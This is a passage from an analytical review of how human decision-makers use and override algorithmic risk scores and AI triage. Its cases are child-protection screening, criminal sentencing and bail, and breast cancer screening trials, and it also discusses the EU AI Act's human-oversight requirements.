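None of these studies shows whether the tools improved diagnoses. At Urbanside, a breast radiologist called a woman back because of an area the tool had not marked. A week later, another radiologist judged from new images that the area was benign. Following the tool might have spared the woman the extra tests, but only long-term follow-up could show whether the benign diagnosis was right. An observer would also need to count the cancers that the tool failed to mark but the radiologists caught.

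Hospital records can cover far more patients than an observer can, but they leave out what radiologists do before they decide. The records that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, for example, could not show whether radiologists who came to reject fewer of an AI's findings had stopped checking them. An observer could see whether the radiologists still scrolled through the scan before agreeing. Linking those observations to patients' later diagnoses would show whether radiologists missed more of the AI's errors when they checked less.

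## Case records from child protection and the courts

Child-protection agencies and courts record thousands of decisions, often with the score that the worker or judge saw. These records contain little about how anyone reasoned, but a family's privacy or a defendant's freedom depended on each decision. None of the systems in this section defers cases; a person sees a score and then decides. The records therefore mainly show how people use their power to override the score.

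### The Allegheny screening score

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, which receives about 15,000 calls a year (*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, 2021). A call worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. Since August 2016, call workers have had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool in detail.

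For each child in a report, the tool predicts the probability that the child will be placed outside the home and the probability that somebody will report the child again. It uses county records on everyone connected with the report, including welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health records, but not what the caller has just said. It converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20, and the call worker sees only the highest score for any child on either prediction.

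If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", though the worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves. Suppose a report concerns two children whose placement scores are 12 and 9, and whose scores for the risk of a further report are 19 and 15. The worker sees a 19 but can decide against an investigation without approval, because neither placement score reaches 18.

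### A fault that displayed wrong scores

After the launch, faulty database queries sometimes returned zero for nonzero inputs, so the tool showed some wrong scores. The county disclosed the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports on which the worker had a choice. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right.

Workers took the tool into account. They chose to investigate about 45% of reports both before and after its launch, but the mix of reports changed. Among reports with a recalculated placement score of 18 or more, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

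Workers also partly compensated for wrong scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. They were less successful at correcting scores that were too high, except among the highest scores.

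This does not show that anyone noticed the fault. A worker who hears an alarming call and finds a long family history may order an investigation whether the score is 13 or 19. The errors were also unusually easy to correct, because workers could look up the right inputs in the county's records. They had learned to do this before the tool existed, but workers hired later may not have. A mistake in how the model weighs those inputs would be harder to spot.

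The 57% also doesn't measure how much overreliance the label caused, because we don't know how many of the same reports workers would have investigated without the label. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not reproduce the fault for reports from before the launch, so they had no earlier group of wrongly labelled reports for comparison.

### Racial gaps and reasons for overriding

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared Allegheny County workers' decisions with those the score alone would have produced. The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis. The table gives the share of children who were investigated, or would have been, under each arrangement.

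| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone, all high-risk children | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Score alone, only "mandatory" children | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that workers reduced the algorithm's racial disparity, because the gap was 17.9 points under the algorithm and 7.1 points under the workers' decisions. The high-risk rule would investigate 58% of all children, more than the workers did, which could account for some of its wider gap. But the much stricter "mandatory" rule also produces a wider gap than the workers' decisions, so the conclusion does not seem to depend on the number of investigations.

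The first two rows show that the gap was almost the same before the tool as after it, so the disparity the workers narrowed was one that would have arisen only if the county had automated the decision. The data do not show that giving workers the score made their own decisions much more equal.

The corrected data also reversed the finding that the score alone was more accurate than workers using it. The score's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 48.4%, while the workers' rose from 46.5% to 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude that either is better. They also doubt that the comparison is fair to workers, who do not see their job as predicting the outcomes the tool predicts.

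Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed and observed child-welfare workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. Workers' reliance on the model's score depended partly on what they knew about a family that the model did not, and on how they compared its abilities with their own. It also depended on pressure from the organisation and on whether the score predicted the outcome they were concerned with. A worker deciding whether a child is safe tonight can reject a high score for long-term risk without thinking it wrong. In the laboratory experiments, her decision would look like underreliance on the model.

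### Outcomes that nobody observes

To judge whether an override was right, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. When an American judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, the records do not show whether that defendant would have missed a court date or committed a new offence if released.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20%. An algorithm would also have released 80, but only 70 of the same people, 12 of whom committed misconduct. The judge jailed the other 10 people the algorithm would have released, and anywhere from none to all of them might have committed misconduct if released. The algorithm's rate could therefore be anywhere from 12/80 = 15% to 22/80 = 27.5%, and the records can't show whether it would have been lower than the judge's.

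Child protection agencies rarely place a child outside the home without an investigation, so a child who is being harmed may look like a low-risk case if nobody investigates. An investigation can also change what happens to a child, for better or worse.

De-Arteaga and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing workers' decisions with the recalculated score instead of with harm to children. That score is only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it can still be wrong. They also found that, among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those that should have scored higher and 15% of the others. This supports the workers' judgement, but only for the families they chose to investigate.

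### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, solved more of the problem by measuring outcomes in hospital records, which include children whom nobody investigated. They linked hospital records for the whole state of Colorado to child-protection records from one county.

The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score summarised family history and did not use the current allegation. Workers wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available, and no rule required them to follow it.

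Grimon and Mills built an index of harm from six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as those for injuries and exposure to drugs. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though this could have been chance (*p* = 0.068). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%.

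This evidence is encouraging but not strong. The researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them or the analysis of the worst 1%. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the declines was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The numbers of new reports and foster placements did not clearly change.

The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about as many families as before, and the relationship between a family's score and its chance of investigation hardly changed. But the children they decided not to investigate seem to have come to less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The teams' notes also mentioned family structure and changes over time more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of a family's history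 left workers freer to think about the current allegation.

If this is right, measures of reliance can miss a prediction's main benefit. An observer who counted how often workers investigated high-scoring children would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

In the trial, a temporary fault also hid the scores of 11% of the children assigned to have one, so workers who were used to seeing scores looked for them and found none. These children had outcomes similar to those of the control group, whose scores the tool always withheld. But, as when the chest radiologist's results failed to load, a missing score gave workers no hint about the case, whereas a deferral might.

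### Would the score have done better alone?

The county could not legally test the score without workers, so Grimon and Mills estimated the best result the score could have achieved alone. They compared the control group's decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores.

Where workers and the score agreed on whether to investigate, the hospital records contained the outcome. Where workers had investigated a child but following the score would not have led to an investigation, the researchers assumed that skipping it would have done no harm. Where only following the score would have led to an investigation, they tried a range of values for how much investigating helps. These assumptions favour the score, yet for realistic values of that benefit, workers with access to the score did slightly better than the score alone would have done. The difference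 was not statistically significant, so the trial gives only limited support to the researchers' claim that people and algorithm together outperform automation.

The researchers also considered a rule that would force workers to investigate the highest-scoring families. In the control group, uninvestigated children with a score of 20 later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When workers could see the score, the figure was about 0.1. Workers who were free to decide how to use the score seem to have already found many of the children that such a rule would catch.

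The results on race are harder to interpret. Workers who did not see the score investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and this gap largely disappeared when workers saw the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children. In the Allegheny records, which cover many more, the overall gap changed little after the county introduced its tool.

### Judges who have other aims

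Judges may also override a score because they have goals other than accurate prediction. Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) first tested whether judges paid attention to the scores by comparing defendants just above and just below the cutoff for a lenient recommendation. These defendants are almost alike, so a sudden change in sentences at the cutoff probably comes from the recommendation.

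Nonviolent defendants who barely qualified for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to be sent to prison or jail than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative to prison or jail to fewer than half of the people for whom the score recommended one.

Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the policy change. This let them measure its effect on reoffending among everyone it covered, without guessing what each imprisoned person would have done if free. They found no robust fall in reoffending and no overall change in imprisonment for nonviolent offences. Over time, judges seemed to use the scores less.

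Age explains part of this. Young defendants had high scores because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that always following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Whether the judges' overrides were mistakes therefore depends on how much youth should count in sentencing.

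Judges also have to consider how the public will see their decisions. Virginia's risk score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, but sentences became shorter on average after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame if they were lenient and the person reoffended. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, which is consistent with recommendations making leniency less risky for judges.

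This protection may not benefit all defendants equally. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research from Kentucky in which judges disregarded lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, racial disparities did not clearly change statewide, but they grew in the courts where the scores seemed to have the most influence.

### How many judges beat the algorithm

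Bail decisions are a better test of predictive skill, because judges may have only one legal aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Under the law there, judges should release most defendants while keeping pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low. Judges saw two risk scores and a recommendation. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

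The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. This way, a judge did not count as less accurate just for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers.

The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used this to estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose that, among defendants with scores below some cutoff, judges who release 80% see a misconduct rate of 14%, and judges who release 90% see 15%. Extending this line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 16% for all defendants below the cutoff. The researchers repeated this for many cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

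The estimate depends on this extrapolation. Without it, if every detained defendant could have been either harmless or certain to commit misconduct, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. The estimate is more reliable where some judges release nearly everyone below a cutoff, because the line then doesn't have to be extended as far.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Nearly 70% of the judges overrode it no more accurately than if they had chosen at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests as misconduct, so judges caring more about one than the other is unlikely to explain why they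 looked unskilled.

The better judges had about the same experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they seem to have made better use of information it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

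The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably, so a court could not reliably use them to let only the best judges override the algorithm. The estimate for the whole group is still informative. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, also notes that 62 judges is a small sample.

The study compares the algorithm alone with judges who saw its output. It can't show how those judges would have decided without the output, so seeing it may have improved their decisions even though most of them still did worse than the algorithm.

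The judges' poor results are consistent with the Allegheny workers' success in correcting faulty scores. The workers' judgements only had to be closer to the recalculated score than the displayed score was, whereas the judges had to predict behaviour better than a working algorithm did. The workers could also look up the inputs that the fault had removed. The judges usually decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and had little time to find out more.

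### What the law expects of the person in charge

The power to override a system can protect people when the system goes wrong. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two reasons for leaving judges this power: the data may contain errors, or something unusual about a case may make the algorithm unreliable. The Allegheny fault is an example of a data error.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters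 Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

Knowing about automation bias might help a person who follows predictions too readily. It would do little for most of the bail judges, whose decisions were worse because they overrode the algorithm. Warning them to trust it less could even make their decisions worse.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues more generally that rules of this kind assume people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its errors, although the evidence suggests that they mostly cannot. In his view, the rules do harm by making flawed algorithms seem safe and by shifting responsibility from the agencies that adopt them to frontline workers. Before the public or its representatives approve an algorithm, he would require the agency to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed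 oversight works.

The best reply is that people's ability to oversee a model depends on how an organisation sets up the work. The Allegheny workers could check the underlying records, and the Colorado teams had information about the current allegation that the model lacked. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that organisations should design oversight to include trained people, enough time and clear responsibilities. They accept that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. They also divide the work between one person who checks individual outputs and others who look for patterns across many cases and retrain or redesign the system.

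This answers the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but much of Green's case still holds. A call worker who sees one wrong score at a time is unlikely to discover a faulty database query, whereas an analyst who compares thousands of scores with the records might find it quickly. An agency still has to show that its own arrangement catches errors, which is close to what Green wants it to prove before it starts using the system. Green would disagree most with Gaube and colleagues about a system already in use without such evidence. His argument implies that the agency should not be using it, while theirs could support improving the oversight first.

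When a model defers some cases to a worker and decides the rest itself, nobody reviews the cases it decides. The worker's power to override therefore protects only the people whose cases the model defers. An organisation can find errors in the other cases only by checking a sample of them or by following what happens to the people concerned.

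## Trials of deferral in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening programmes can discover many of a model's mistakes, because many missed cancers cause symptoms within a couple of years. They also have a strong reason to try deferral, since radiologists are scarce and about 99% of the scans they read show no cancer. Three trials, in Sweden, Germany and Spain, used a model's score to sort the scans of about 600,000 women.

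### Double reading, recall and interval cancer

In most European programmes, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (double reading). Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe what happens next in Germany. If either radiologist finds the scan suspicious, the two discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound. For every 1,000 women screened this way, about 111 scans go to a conference and about 38 women are recalled. About 6 of those 38 women have cancer, so roughly 85% of recalls are false alarms.

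An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They make up about 30% of all cancers in screened women, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Some grow quickly after screening and others do not show up on a mammogram, so not all interval cancers are readers' mistakes.

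Sensitivity in these trials is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening detected. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme did not recall. The number of cancers detected can mislead on its own because it can include overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the woman. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence that earlier detection helps.

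The three trials left different amounts of work to people:

| | MASAI (Sweden) | PRAIM (Germany) | Spanish trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring scans | One radiologist reads them | Two radiologists read them, with a "normal" tag | Nobody reads them |
| Other scans | Two radiologists read those with the top score | Two radiologists read them | Two radiologists read them |
| Help for the radiologist | Marks on suspicious areas | An alert if she clears a highly suspicious scan | AI support on every scan she reads |
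| Comparison | Women assigned at random | Radiologists chose when to use the AI | Both methods applied to every woman |

Only the Spanish trial tested full selective prediction, with a model deciding cases alone. In MASAI, the model's score determined how many people read a scan, and in PRAIM it changed only what the readers saw.

### MASAI: one radiologist or two

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Transpara, a commercial AI system, gave each scan in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about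 90% of the scans went to a single radiologist.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers screening detected in each of the two groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results, including two years of interval cancers.

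| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main question was whether interval cancers would become more common when radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which narrowly rules out an increase of more than 20%. It does not establish a decrease, because the difference could be due to chance.

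The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it could have occurred without any fall in interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so screening with AI detected 76 more cancers but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. If none of those 76 would otherwise have come to light within two years, there would have been no fall in interval cancers, but sensitivity would still have risen from 74% to 338/(338 + 93) = 78%.

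Finding those cancers early may still have helped. Fifty-three of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, and these were mostly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous. Later screening rounds could show how many of the 76 cancers the radiologists would otherwise have found a few years later.

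Sorting alone can't explain why radiologists found more cancers in the AI group. Taking the second radiologist off 90% of scans removed a chance to notice a cancer, and scans with a score of 10 got two readings, as they would have without the AI. Unless the difference was due to chance, the radiologists must have read the scans differently, because reading them as before would have found no more cancers than in the control group.

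The marks on suspicious areas are the most likely reason. But radiologists might also have looked harder at scans they knew to be high-risk, or been less tired because they had fewer scans to read. The control group had neither the sorting nor the marks, so the trial cannot separate these effects. Doing so would have required two more groups, one with the marks but full double reading, and one with the sorting but no marks.

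### PRAIM: a tag before reading and an alert afterwards

PRAIM ran in the German screening programme from July 2021 to February 2023, with 119 radiologists and 461,818 women in the analysis. The AI system, Vara MG, sorts scans into three groups. It tagged 57% as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and left the rest untagged. It classed about 1.5% of scans as highly suspicious, but did not show radiologists this label at first.

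A feature called the safety net applies to the highly suspicious scans. A radiologist first reads the scan without help. If she judges it clear, an alert marks the suspicious area, and she has to accept or reject the suggestion. Many laboratory experiments also have people answer before they see the prediction, but here the radiologists were reading real patients' scans.

Eisemann and colleagues counted 3,959 scans in the AI group that were suspicious enough to trigger an alert. Radiologists had already called 1,726 of these suspicious, so they saw alerts on the other 2,233. They accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected 1,156, a switch fraction of 48%. After the consensus conferences, the programme recalled 541 of the women with accepted alerts. Of those recalled, 204 (38%) had cancer, more than twice the usual share among recalled women.

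Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This claim may be too strong, because the second radiologist read the scans independently and might have flagged some of them anyway. A bigger gap in the evidence is that some of the 1,156 women whose alerts were rejected may have had cancer, which the researchers will know only after two to three years of follow-up.

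After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall was about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, so overdiagnosis is a concern here too. The alerts led to about 0.8 diagnoses per 1,000 women in the AI group, so they could account for most of the increase.

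How much reading time the "normal" tag saved is unknown. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan with the tag and 67 seconds on one without it. The medians were 16 seconds for tagged scans, 30 for unlabelled ones and 99 for highly suspicious ones. But a scan with nothing suspicious on it takes less time to read anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times in the control group for comparison.

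The AI also classified the control group's scans, so it is possible to check roughly whether the "normal" tag made radiologists less careful. In both groups, radiologists sent about 5% of the "normal" scans to a conference. Among all the "normal" scans, they found cancer on 20 of 154,891 in the AI group and 25 of 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found 36 cancers in the AI group. A gap this small could be due to chance or to differences between the groups, but one would also expect it if some radiologists relaxed when they saw the tag. Even if the tag caused radiologists to miss those 16 cancers, the alerts led to many more diagnoses.

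Two radiologists still read every scan in PRAIM, so the trial mainly tests the effect of showing people predictions rather than deferring cases to them. The software's sorting did change how some radiologists worked, because it offered a list of only "normal" scans, which they read one after another.

### When radiologists choose which scans to read with AI

Radiologists in PRAIM decided scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer. A scan counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers used that viewer. The researchers discovered during the study that some radiologists read the scans tagged "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because notes made in one viewer did not display properly in the other at consensus conferences.

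As a result, the AI group had a disproportionate share of healthy women. The AI had tagged 59% of scans in that group as normal, compared with 53% in the control group. A simple comparison of detection rates, 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, would have understated the AI's benefit.

The researchers changed their analysis plan to correct for this with overlap weighting. They estimated the probability *e* that a scan would be in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had the tag. Each scan in the AI group then gets a weight of 1 − *e*, and each scan in the control group a weight of *e*. If a pair of radiologists uses the AI viewer for 80 of 100 tagged scans, each of those 80 gets a weight of 0.2 and each of the other 20 a weight of 0.8. If the pair uses it for 30 of 100 untagged scans, the weights are 0.7 for those 30 and 0.3 for the other 70.

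| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged scans, before weighting | 80 | 20 |
| Untagged scans, before weighting | 30 | 70 |
| Tagged scans, after weighting | 80 × 0.2 = 16 | 20 × 0.8 = 16 |
| Untagged scans, after weighting | 30 × 0.7 = 21 | 70 × 0.3 = 21 |

After weighting, both groups have the same mix of scans, and radiologists who nearly always or almost never used the AI count for little.

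Eisemann and colleagues chose this method because it removed the bias in simulated data. They also ran the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. The placebo should have had no effect, and they estimated its effect at 0.8%. Adjusting for age, breast density and screening round did not change the main result.

Weighting can correct only for the variables the researchers included, and the tag divides scans into just two classes. Of the untagged scans, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group were suspicious enough to trigger an alert. This difference may reflect which radiologists used the AI, in which case the weighting corrects for it. Otherwise, the AI group had slightly more women with likely cancers, and the estimated benefit is too high.

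Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled the studies of AI-supported screening published up to 2025. Cancer detection rose by 22% in studies without random assignment and by 13% in randomised and paired trials, though the 13% rise could have been due to chance. They warn that confounding, a hidden difference between the groups, would produce this pattern. This is less of a concern for PRAIM because detection rose even more in MASAI (by 29%), which randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI.

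### The Spanish trial: scans that nobody reads

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal". Radiologists would have read 57% fewer scans. The programme would have missed the 20 cancers they found on those scans, but detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. Recall would have been 15.0% lower, because nobody would have raised false alarms on the unread scans.

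This calculation relies on the fixed-human assumption, because it reuses decisions from radiologists who were also reading the tagged scans.

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a later trial by a Spanish team, with 31,301 women between March 2022 and January 2024. Every woman's scan went through both ordinary double reading and a parallel procedure that used AI. In the AI procedure, the model declared low-risk scans normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support.

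The second procedure reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised the detection rate by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But the proportion of women recalled for further assessment rose by 14.8% (95% confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%), and the trial did not show that this increase stayed within the preset limit.

Recall fell by 15% in the German calculation and rose by about the same amount in the Spanish trial, so a programme can't assume that recalls will fall just because people read fewer scans. These results don't prove that the fixed-human assumption made the German calculation wrong, because the two programmes differ. The Spanish radiologists had the AI's support on every scan they read, whereas the German radiologists saw an alert only after they had cleared a scan.

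An unread scan can't lead to a recall or a diagnosis, so both increases must come from the scans that people read. As in MASAI, the trial introduced the AI's support and the changed mix of scans together, so it cannot separate their effects.

Some women had ordinary digital mammograms, and others had digital breast tomosynthesis, the three-dimensional form. The workload fell by about the same amount for both (62.1% and 65.5%), so the sorting must have been similar. But detection and recall rose only for the ordinary mammograms, by 1.6 per 1,000 women and 1.3 percentage points respectively. If leaving scans unread always made radiologists readier to recall women, both should have risen for tomosynthesis too. Perhaps the AI's marks add less when the radiologist already has a three-dimensional image. The two groups of women may also have differed.

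A paired trial has the advantage of comparing the two procedures on the same women. But ordinary double reading still covered every scan, including the low-risk ones, and radiologists who knew this may have read differently than they would without that backup. The design also makes it hard to measure the effect on interval cancers, because a cancer missed by one procedure could still be found by the other and treated.

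In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, radiologists did not see the AI's results, so the AI could not influence their first reading. A scan with a high enough AI score went to the consensus conference even if no radiologist had flagged it, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist plus the AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. The gain in detection is much smaller than in the three trials where radiologists saw the AI's output. This fits the idea that marks and alerts help people see more, though ScreenTrustCAD also differed in other ways.

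### How people read a riskier mix of scans

Sorting the scans made cancer more common among those that got the most attention. In PRAIM, screening detected about 14 cancers per 1,000 scans without the "normal" tag, compared with 6 per 1,000 among all scans. In the Spanish trial, people read a little over a third of the scans, and about 20 of every 1,000 they read led to a cancer diagnosis.

The change may have been greater in MASAI. In the retrospective comparison of software versions, version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave its top score to 87% of cancers detected at screening. If the share was the same in the trial, about 55 of every 1,000 scans with two readers showed a detectable cancer, compared with about 1 in 1,000 scans with one reader.

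This second group could be the greater worry. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), and a single reader has nobody to catch her mistakes. The German radiologists who worked through lists of "normal" scans would have found a cancer about once in 8,000 scans. This rarity might explain the hint of missed cancers there just as well as the tag does. If radiologists read all the scans in one mixed list, the sorting would not change how often they come across a cancer.

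In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence and artificial intelligence decision support*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied a much more extreme mix of women with and without cancer. Three breast radiologists read old mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Without being told the proportion, they read every scan without AI, then again six weeks later with an AI's score and marks. The researchers compared both rounds with the decisions that other radiologists had made when the women first came for screening.

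| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, cancer rare | 61% | 98% |
| Study, half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The study radiologists recalled far more women, with and without cancer, than the original radiologists had. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common in the scans and unconsciously lowered their threshold. In signal detection terms, their criterion was about −0.2, compared with 0.9 for the original radiologists. They were also worse at telling scans with cancer from scans without it, with a *d*′ of about 1.3 compared with 2.4. The high proportion of cancers is unlikely to fully explain the lower *d*′, because only the original radiologists knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies and made decisions that affected real patients.

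Seeing the AI's output moved the radiologists back towards ordinary screening. They changed 168 of their individual readings from suspicious to clear, 57 of them wrongly, and only 6 from clear to suspicious. After the consensus discussions, they missed 39 cancers with the AI that they had caught without it, and caught 16 that they had missed without it. The threshold for the AI's label suited an ordinary screening population. When the same threshold is used on a deferred set with many cancers, the labels can lead people to clear scans that they were right to doubt. However, the radiologists always did the round with the AI second, so some of the change could be due to practice.

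The trials, in which cancer was far rarer, show no consistent sign of such a large shift. Ciurescu and colleagues found little overall change in recall across studies (a ratio of 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 1.12). In MASAI, the AI group had 772 false alarms and the control group had 765, even though the AI group had 48,000 fewer readings and so fewer chances for somebody to raise a false alarm. Radiologists may have become readier to call a scan suspicious, because of the marks or because they knew the scan's score.

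None of the trials can show how a radiologist would have read the same deferred scans in an ordinary list. A hospital could test this by mixing the same set of scans into two lists, one with the usual variety and one of scans the model had deferred, with no marks or scores in either. Telling only half of the radiologists where the second list came from would also show whether knowing this affects their readings.

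### The companies behind the systems

The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the government funded MASAI. One of its researchers, Kristina Lång, had worked with ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, on *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021). The team behind the Spanish trial had also published with ScreenPoint, in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023).

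Vara was more directly involved in PRAIM. The paper lists Vara among the researchers' affiliations, and the company monitored the AI's predictions during the study. Its involvement matters more than it would in a randomised trial, because the researchers had to choose a new method of analysis after data collection had begun. They have published the anonymised data and their code, so others can test whether the result depends on that choice.

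Companies also update their products, which can change who reads a scan. Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM. In the comparison of software versions, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. The share of interval cancers with the top score stayed at about 45%. With either version, MASAI's rule would have assigned only one radiologist to the scans of more than half of the women who later had an interval cancer.
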